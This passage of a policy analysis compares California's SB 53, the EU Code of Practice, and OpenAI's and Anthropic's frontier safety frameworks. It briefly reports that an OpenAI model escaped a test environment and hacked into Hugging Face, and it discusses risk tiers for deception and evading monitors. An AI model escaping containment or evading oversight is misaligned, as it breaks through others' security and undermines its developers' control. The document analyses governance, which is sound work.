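The public may learn of a weakened commitment only after the company has acted on the change. For example, a developer might delete its promise of outside testing on 1 March, release a model without outside testing on 2 March, and publish the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. The statute doesn't specify which version bound the company on 2 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version did, because it was the only one the public had. A careful company would avoid the question by publishing the new version before the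 release, which might take a day. ARI is therefore right that a commitment lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Outsiders will still see that the commitment is gone, as the reply argues, but the value of that depends on whether customers, employees or legislators react.

The Code gives the regulator more information than the public. According to the European Commission's text, signatories must include a changelog with every framework update, explaining how and why they changed it, and must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the public gets a summary only when one is needed to reduce risks.

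The Code also makes it harder for developers to loosen their risk criteria just before a launch. Signatories must finalise their framework, including the criteria for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. They may go ahead only if the model meets those criteria, with a safety margin for mistakes in testing. Developers still choose the criteria and can revise them later, but they must justify them to the AI Office, which can compare criteria across companies. California has no equivalent process for justifying criteria to a regulator.

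### One text for several regulators

Regulators use different terms for the risks they cover: SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", and the Code concerns the broader "systemic risk". A company writing one document for both can define each term and track which commitments apply to it, or it can refer to "severe harms" without specifying what that covers. The vaguer wording is shorter and needs no revision when Illinois or another state adds a definition.

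Publication creates a second difficulty. A signatory of the Code must estimate when it expects one of its models to pass the highest risk level that any of its models has reached so far. That is useful to a regulator and valuable to a competitor, and California has no such requirement. If the company puts the estimate in a framework that serves both jurisdictions, California's rules require it to publish the document, and it must then redact the estimate and justify the redaction. If it puts an extra safety promise in the same document for the AI Office's benefit, California's attorney general can enforce that promise too. A company that wants to be candid with Brussels therefore has a reason to keep a separate text for Brussels, or to say less in the shared one. (Separate texts can also divide law from policy, as with Anthropic, which keeps its compliance document apart from its voluntary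 one.)

Overlapping rules don't make vague commitments unavoidable. In November 2025, METR revised its sample framework to address both the Code and SB 53, marking which passages came from which source. The revision added sections, including one on reports about internal use. The sample commits its imaginary developer to run tests lighter than a full risk assessment each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and to repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. METR doesn't consider the sample state of the art or recommend it as a policy, and will never have to comply with it, but the sample does show that one document can serve both regimes and still make specific commitments.

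### When the minimum replaces the practice

While frameworks were voluntary, a company could stand out by promising more than its rivals. Now every large developer that follows SB 53 can call itself compliant, and a customer or journalist may not look further. Inside a company, someone who wants to drop an expensive step can point out that no law requires it. SB 53 does little to counter this, because it encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in the reports they publish with new models but expressly doesn't require it.

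Suppose there are ten useful safety practices. Company A follows eight of them voluntarily, Company B follows one, and a new law requires three. B goes up to three. If A stays at eight, the combined total rises from nine to eleven. If A drops to three, the total falls to six, even though both companies obey the law. By this crude count, the law does harm only if A gives up more than two practices.

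Tran argues that SB 53 formalises what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did, and compels transparency from those that hadn't followed best practice. Her example is xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. This is a serious reply to the claim that the law lowers standards, because the least careful developer may matter more to the public than the average one. But it leaves open what happens to A. In July 2025, Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, described the Code as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate the norms shaping global expectations of developers. Such a norm would raise B's standards, but it could raise or lower A's.

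There is some evidence that companies don't always prefer a low minimum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked in 2026 for SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, and monitoring of models during training and evaluation for attempts to break through other organisations' security. Tran lists OpenAI among the companies that had lobbied against the bill. The request came after one of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore already under pressure to act on security, and the new duties would bind its competitors as well. Even so, the request is evidence against the view that developers simply want as little law as possible.

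### The same safeguard in two wordings

A company that wants to keep criminals from using its model to hack could write either of these sentences. Both are invented, but the threshold in the first comes from METR's sample.

- Precise: "Once a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, we will verify every customer's identity before giving access to its advanced cyber capabilities."
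- Vague: "We apply access controls appropriate to the cyber capabilities of our models."

The company trains a model that passes the threshold and releases it. A software fault then lets 300 customers use the advanced capabilities for three weeks without an identity check, but nobody is harmed.

Under SB 53, the company that wrote the precise sentence has broken its own framework. It is unclear whether the fault counts as one violation or 300, so the theoretical maximum fine could be anywhere from $1 million to $300 million. A court would probably treat an honest fault that harmed no one as minor. If the company had also announced that it verified every customer, the good-faith exception should cover the announcement, provided the company reasonably believed it. The company that wrote the vague sentence would be much harder to penalise, because the attorney general would have to show that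 its controls weren't "appropriate", a word the company left undefined. It would be nearly as safe from a penalty if it had never built an identity check.

The Code reverses much of this. For cyber risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. The vague sentence meets none of these requirements, so a company that uses it falls short of the Code before any fault occurs and must show its compliance with the AI Act another way. The precise sentence provides a measurable tier, but the company now also needs a higher one because its model has passed the first. After the fault, the company must record the lapse and its causes in its next framework assessment, and plan a remedy if the lapse could recur. If it no longer judges the risk acceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model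 as necessary.

The EU's maximum fine is also far larger than a likely Californian penalty for one lapse. So where the Code requires precise commitments, vague ones are riskier for a signatory. The argument that liability leads companies to make vague promises is strongest for companies that have not signed the Code and for subjects where the Code's requirements are loose.

The Code requires measurable thresholds but only a "high-level description" of the safeguards that go with each one. The details belong in a separate report on each model, which goes to the AI Office. The following wording would therefore satisfy the Code and leave California with little to enforce: "Once a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, we will strengthen our access controls." A company that wants a single text for the EU and California has good reason to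 state its thresholds precisely but stay vague about the safeguards, which are what protect people.

### How much detail should California demand?

California could make soft wording less attractive by deciding how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines the implementation of SB 53. Its summary lists the detail of frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, alongside which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The summary doesn't recommend a particular level of detail. It defends an approach in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. If verification is the aim, frameworks must contain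 claims definite enough to check, and "appropriate access controls" is too vague.

The Carnegie report bases its case for restraint on what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. A detailed template written today could require every company to describe the wrong things. This is a fair concern about rules that prescribe particular safeguards, but a weaker objection to requiring companies to be specific about the safeguards they choose.

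Several of the people behind the report have since changed jobs, according to its notes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer of the report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Two other writers moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar also co-led the expert group whose 2025 report for Newsom first outlined the "trust but verify" approach. The people who moved had finished their work on the Carnegie report by then, and their moves don't make its advice wrong, but they are a reason to look for support from people with no stake in SB 53 or the companies it covers.

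Newsom has moved closer to ARI's position. On 18 November 2026 his office announced, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommendations that the state set baseline standards all AI companies must follow, instead of letting them set their own. The recommendations also include mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown, so they address ARI's complaints about standards, verification and emergencies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the governor presented them as a blueprint for legislation, and that legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

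A state minimum would rule out the weakest frameworks, but companies would still face a penalty for breaking their own promises. A company that met the minimum would therefore still have a legal reason to promise nothing beyond it. Legislators could weaken that reason by extending the good-faith exception to voluntary promises above the minimum, but this would make those promises easier to break.

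## What did OpenAI put in one document for California and the EU?

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document for both California and the EU. The company designates the document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that it owes the EU's AI Office. OpenAI had signed the Code in the summer of 2025, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat signatories of the Code as compliant with state rules. California didn't, so the company had two sets of duties to meet.

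OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. It keeps an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that go beyond the law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the new one applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. The Frontier Governance Framework is therefore good evidence of what a large developer thinks the law requires it to write down.

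The EU's written standard is high. The Code calls for a state-of-the-art framework, which it defines, in a passage METR reproduces, as one that goes beyond best practice. OpenAI commits to keeping its document state-of-the-art. METR's sample framework is a useful comparison because METR says it is meant to meet or exceed both the Code and SB 53.

### One process for both regimes

OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and describes one process for all of them. Under this process, OpenAI identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, tests the model against capability tiers before deployment, chooses safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

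OpenAI's process covers every model that falls under either law. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. No state law requires a framework for it, but OpenAI's process still applies, with no exception for American users. This is only a mild sign that overlapping rules push developers to the stricter standard, because testing a model for Europe adds no cost elsewhere.

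OpenAI's list of risks draws on both laws. The entries on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are nearly identical to those in METR's sample, which takes its list from the Code. The loss-of-control entry starts with the EU's idea that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, then adds California's idea that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The fourth entry, harmful manipulation, comes only from the EU, but OpenAI includes it for all covered models.

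OpenAI also says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it enough. SB 53 does not require this. The promise resembles the Seoul pledge to withhold a model, and it applies everywhere. California's attorney general can enforce it because it is in the company's SB 53 framework. Proving a breach would be hard, though, since OpenAI gives no probability or scale of harm at which a risk stops being acceptable.

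### Scores on the eight points

Some points contain two kinds of promise, so the table gives the main score and notes any exception.

| Point | What OpenAI wrote | Score | Against SB 53 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Weapons, cyber, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Promised everywhere; manipulation only mentioned without content | Wider than SB 53; has the Code's four main categories |
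| Thresholds fixed in advance | Three tiers each for weapons, cyber and loss of control; no deployment above acceptable risk | Promised everywhere | More than SB 53 requires; no tiers for manipulation |
| Outside evaluation or audit | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Mentioned without content | Probably enough for SB 53; below the Code |
| Internal use of models | The process covers internal models "in some cases" | Mentioned without content | Thin even for SB 53 |
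| Security of model weights | Encryption, access controls, logging, outside security audits | Promised everywhere | Meets SB 53; names no class of attacker to keep out |
| Who oversees | One company responsible for SB 53, another for the Code | Promised only in a named jurisdiction | Follows each regime in its own territory |
| How often updated | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Promised everywhere; updates to model reports and remediation plans only for the EU | Matches SB 53 |
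| What is published | The framework, its changelog and details of assessments at each launch | Promised everywhere | Matches SB 53; the AI Office is owed a fuller text |

On five of the eight points, OpenAI mostly made promises that apply everywhere. But the promises on model weight security and yearly review are weak evidence, because every theory predicts that they would be worldwide. Manipulation, outside evaluation, internal use and publication are better tests. Publication is the only one of these four on which OpenAI made a concrete promise that matches the strictest rule, and SB 53 already required that promise.

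OpenAI does not commit to outside evaluation, writing only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", among them independent evaluators. METR's sample commits the developer to giving outside evaluators access to its most capable models, including their reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards, for every identified risk, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it approaches using third parties, and "may" is arguably an honest description. People can still learn what happened in a given case from the report that SB 53 requires with each release.

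A low score here doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the Code, because the public document only summarizes the EU text. The full text is not public and may contain a firm promise of outside testing, or anything else missing from the summary. For California, the 20 pages are the whole SB 53 framework, so the attorney general probably couldn't use SB 53 to enforce a promise that appears only in the EU text.

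OpenAI applies its process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but doesn't specify the cases. The danger with internal use is that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage this risk, so this is the passage most open to challenge under California's law. The risk is serious, since the OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face less than two months later escaped from a test environment, not a product.

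The section on securing model weights is the most specific in the document. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, logging, staff screening, and outside audits against two established security standards. Most of these are practices a large company would have anyway, so promising them carries little legal risk. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, whereas METR, in the August 2025 version of its sample, tied the cyber threshold to a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, at which most malicious attackers could not steal the weights.

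OpenAI treats the two regimes differently in three ways. It promises to update its report on a model when it has reason to believe its judgement of acceptable risk no longer holds, but only for models subject to the AI Act. It promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't kept its commitments, but only under the Code. And it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", responsible for the Code.

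The carve-out for model reports matters most to readers outside Europe. Suppose OpenAI trains a released model further and it becomes much better at hacking. OpenAI has promised the EU a new risk assessment and an updated report in that case. According to the law firm Steptoe, SB 53 requires a new public report only if the model counts as new or substantially modified, so whether Americans get one may depend on how OpenAI classifies the change. They would still benefit from the new assessment, since the model is the same, but they might not be able to read about it.

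Even OpenAI's EU promise is weaker than METR's version. Under METR's version, a developer repeats the full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, while OpenAI only decides every six months whether to update its report. METR exempts a model only if its capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and uses available to it have all stayed the same, whereas OpenAI exempts a model whose capabilities haven't materially changed. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would therefore need a full assessment under METR's version, but OpenAI could skip its six-monthly update. OpenAI might still update the report under its general promise to do so after a serious incident or when its judgement of the risk no longer holds.

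OpenAI's document also leaves out the Code's requested estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier, which is unsurprising because competitors can read the document.

### Manipulation comes back without a test

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk when it updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, about three months before the Commission released the Code. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reserves tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria. According to the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead address persuasion through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune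 (2025) reported that this meant monitoring how people use the models after release.

Thirteen months later, harmful manipulation was one of four systemic risks in the Frontier Governance Framework. The Code almost certainly explains this, since SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation and OpenAI had removed the nearest equivalent from its own policy. Judged by who changed what and when, this is good evidence of a de facto effect on a document, because an EU category now appears in the framework that OpenAI applies to all covered models, including in America.

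OpenAI's method hardly changed, though. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, defines no tiers, and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. That is roughly its position of April 2025. METR's sample, by contrast, defines tiers for every selected risk and always includes one that the developer's models haven't reached. (Oddly, OpenAI's section on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" although none appears there. A tier may exist in the unpublished EU text, or the phrase may be a drafting slip.)

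Monitoring is a reasonable way to address propaganda campaigns, because the damage depends on how many accounts spread the propaganda and who sees it, and a test of the model alone can't measure either. But the EU's category is wider. In METR's version, it covers distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised appeals. OpenAI's definition keeps the distortion of behaviour, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns. A chatbot that misled one finance minister in private would easily fit the EU's description but would fit OpenAI's examples poorly. Watching for suspicious networks of accounts wouldn't find it, whereas experimenters can test before release how well a model changes people's minds.

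### The same thresholds with the consequences left out

Much of the new document comes straight from the older Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, the new Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat those thresholds almost word for word. At Tier 2 a model can help a novice create a known threat, and at Tier 3 it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one or complete the whole process itself. The cyber tiers are also close copies.

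The older policy also sets requirements for each threshold. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs security controls at a specified standard, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework attaches none of these requirements to its thresholds. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations tailored to a model's capability and says it will withhold deployment if the risk remains unacceptable. Its safeguards are less specific than its thresholds, as one would expect of a single text for both regimes.

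The difference mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited that finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for pausing some training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. The post relies on the Preparedness Framework's threshold. The compliance document would not clearly have required OpenAI to stop training, because its firmest rule is about deployment. The framework may not have required the whole pause either. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, and whether that is consistent with the framework's "halt further development" depends on whether those controls already met the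 Critical standard.

OpenAI's document for California and the EU illustrates severe harm with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It appears to follow California's definition, which is narrower than the EU's because the EU also counts kinds of damage that can't be measured in deaths. But California's thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which reserves "severe harm" for death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's death toll is dozens of times lower, and its damage figure is more than a hundred times lower.

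The law made OpenAI's definition stricter on this point, but it is unclear how much that changes in practice. OpenAI wrote the High and Critical thresholds with the larger catastrophes in mind and carried them over with few changes. An attack that kills 80 people now counts as severe, but OpenAI has not added a tier designed to show when a model could contribute to such an attack.

The compliance document is stronger than OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework in two places. It has tiers for loss of control that mention deception and evading monitors, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The Framework treats deception and long-range autonomy as research subjects and sets no thresholds for them. The compliance document also omits a clause in the Framework that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided OpenAI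 says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

The Preparedness Framework is itself a fairly soft baseline. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but underspecified. Its main complaint was that OpenAI didn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's promise on outside testing, for instance, applies only if the company decides that a release warrants it and testers are available, though that is still a stronger commitment than "may".

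Some of what the law requires appears only in OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes the Code's requirement that signatories define and assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation. The Frontier Governance Framework names the two responsible companies and the boards that review major updates, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on deployment. According to that appendix, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but can't block a release, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

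The same institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, judged the industry similarly in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reported that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. All three complaints apply to OpenAI's document. For example, its tiers are defined only in words, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets a numerical threshold for one danger, AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

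### Which framework applied before May?

OpenAI published the new document almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its Preparedness Framework appears to have served as its SB 53 framework until then. The best evidence is a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. In the model's safety report, OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

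The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own policy required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law and argued about what its policy meant. It apparently didn't argue that the policy was the wrong document. This is indirect evidence that the policy was the right one, since a company can defend its conduct without conceding which text binds it.

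OpenAI argued that the safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed this model lacked. The policy does mention autonomy, but in a column describing the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards without that condition, which supports the Midas Project's position. In OpenAI's favour, the policy elsewhere lists a report on misalignment as a response to long-range autonomy, and it accepts evidence that a model can't act autonomously as one way to show that the risk is under control.

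OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, which seems fair, but ambiguity is a weak excuse from the company that wrote the wording and could have amended it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said he didn't find the documents ambiguous at all. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

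The framework that OpenAI published less than four months later has no comparable requirement for misalignment safeguards at the second cyber tier, so nobody could bring the same complaint under it. This is what we would expect if companies promise less when they are liable for their own words. It doesn't prove that, because OpenAI hasn't given liability as a reason, and a summary written to the Code's outline would be less detailed anyway.

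The older policy, the Preparedness Framework, still has some legal force. OpenAI still publishes it and says that the two documents together describe its practices. If the company broke the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could probably argue that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk. But that claim would be harder to win than a claim that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework, because of the good-faith exception.

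### Has OpenAI revised it since?

OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of either document by mid-November 2026, though the evidence is thin. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company policies, recorded only formatting changes to OpenAI's announcement page in September, and it follows that page rather than the framework itself. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described the planned revision as a rewrite.

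OpenAI's practices have changed a good deal. By August it required automated monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimated that this monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from one stage to the next and says that frontier training should run without live internet access. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

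OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose updates to it. Dissolving the team wouldn't by itself put OpenAI in breach, because the role could still exist and the framework doesn't require the people listed to propose updates.

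OpenAI has had almost no need to revise the document because its wording is vague. The promise of "appropriate" mitigations covers both the controls OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack and the much stricter ones it adopted afterwards. OpenAI could tighten its controls without changing any text that California can enforce, and it could loosen them in the same way.

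## What does Anthropic promise under the law, and what only voluntarily?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also keeps separate documents for its legal obligations and its own policy, and did so before OpenAI. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The company said then that it would use this document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

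The voluntary policy is more than two years older than the compliance framework. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and it was the first such document from any AI company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks.

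### Neither text contains the other

On its transparency page of July 2026, Anthropic lists four risks that the compliance framework covers: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The framework sorts models into capability tiers for these risks and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

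The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, cover different risks. They concern AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI with extensive access to sensitive assets, and AI that automates research, especially AI research. The policy has no threshold for hacking, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons. Automated research doesn't appear in either of Anthropic's descriptions of the compliance framework, and SB 53 doesn't list it as a risk.

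The two texts also use "catastrophic risk" in different senses. In the scaling policy, Anthropic uses the term for dangers such as existential threats, and a footnote leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under SB 53, whose damage threshold is $1 billion, but would fall far short of the scaling policy's sense of the term. Williams and Freund suggest that a similar distinction may explain why the policy no longer mentions nuclear or cyber risks, though Anthropic gave no explanation and had never made cyber risk a formal category.

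Yet Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was withholding Mythos from the public over hacking risks, which no threshold in its voluntary policy would have required. In its safety report on two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had tested risks in areas outlined in both documents, so a reader needs both to know what the company assesses.

The table scores both texts, but the scores for the compliance framework are provisional because they are based on Anthropic's short descriptions of it. A dash means only that the descriptions don't cover the point. The framework itself almost certainly covers more, because SB 53 requires it to address every matter on the statute's list.

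| Point | Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic describes it | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Promised everywhere: weapons, hacking, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Promised everywhere: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Promised everywhere: capability tiers | Promised everywhere, but the strongest safeguards are only recommendations to the industry |
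| Outside evaluation or audit | – | Promised everywhere: outside review of some risk reports, and a roughly yearly check of procedures |
| Internal use of models | – | Promised everywhere: risk reports cover the riskiest internal models |
| Security of model weights | Covered, but no measures given | Promised everywhere: current protections or better |
| Who oversees | – | Promised everywhere: a named officer, the chief executive, the board and an independent trust |
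| How often updated | – | Promised everywhere: changes published by the day they take effect; no fixed review interval |
| What is published | Promised everywhere: the framework | Promised everywhere: the policy, and a redacted risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's voluntary policy, unlike OpenAI's compliance document, contains no carve-outs, and it sets a shorter deadline for publishing changes than California's 30 days. But it is poor evidence that overlapping rules push developers to the strictest standard, because Anthropic introduced much of it for reasons of its own.

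### When did manipulation enter the compliance framework?

The December 2025 announcement lists three areas: hacking, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 the transparency page has the same sentence with "and harmful manipulation" added at the end. The four areas now match, in order, the four main categories METR took from the Code for its sample framework. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, so the EU is the obvious source of the addition.

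The public descriptions don't show whether Anthropic added the category in an update or whether the first version included it and the announcement, which was about a Californian law, left it out. The Code's duties had applied for more than four months when Anthropic published the framework, and Anthropic had said that summer that it intended to sign the Code. Both facts make it more likely that the first version included the category. But Anthropic updated its page ten days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which would have been a natural time to add a missing category. If an update added it and the change was material, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish its reasons, so a dated justification would answer the question.

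In either case, an EU category now appears in the document that Anthropic uses for California, and the description applies it to "our frontier models" without naming a place. The same is true of OpenAI's document. At both companies, manipulation is in the compliance text but has no threshold in the voluntary policy, which suggests that they included it because of the law and would not otherwise have ranked it among their gravest risks. The descriptions give no testing method, so it is unclear how seriously Anthropic tests for manipulation.

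### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that this had not happened yet.

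Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was always conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think the company let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, but they also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They add that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

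Some evidence suggests that one threshold was becoming uncomfortable for Anthropic. The old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. In Anthropic's favour, it had still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage.

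What remains of the pause pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, a category that corresponds to its threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay until it can.
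- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safety or delay until it does.

If Anthropic has two rivals at the frontier, one careful and one reckless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not all of its rivals are careful. One reckless rival is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, and a race with at least one reckless company is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic does promise a "significant effort" to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay in order to do so.

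This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge to withhold unsafe models, which Anthropic still lists among its commitments on its transparency page. The Code is also stricter here. According to the text quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's test of acceptable risk applies to decisions to develop and use a model as well as to release it. A developer could write criteria that allow for what its rivals do, but it would have to defend them to the AI Office. So a company that follows the Code still owes the EU something close to the promise that Anthropic withdrew from its voluntary policy. On this point the voluntary policy is now less demanding than the law, the reverse of what Anthropic said in December.

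Version 3.0 also turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The most important is security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment for more capable models. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

### What it added, and later versions

In exchange, Anthropic committed to two new publications, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a risk report that comes out every three to six months. The roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". Each risk report must set out the threats the company considers, the evidence on what its models can and tend to do, the safeguards in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, and internal models that add significant risk. If Anthropic's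 case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint a majority of the board.

Anthropic promises to bring in an independent reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions leave out something a safety researcher would consider important. Otherwise, it says it will "work toward" regular review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, sees a nearly unredacted text, and publishes its findings. Williams and Freund had a rather negative first impression of the new policy but came to see it more favorably, partly because no other frontier company explains its decisions in such a structured way. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and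 decides what to redact.

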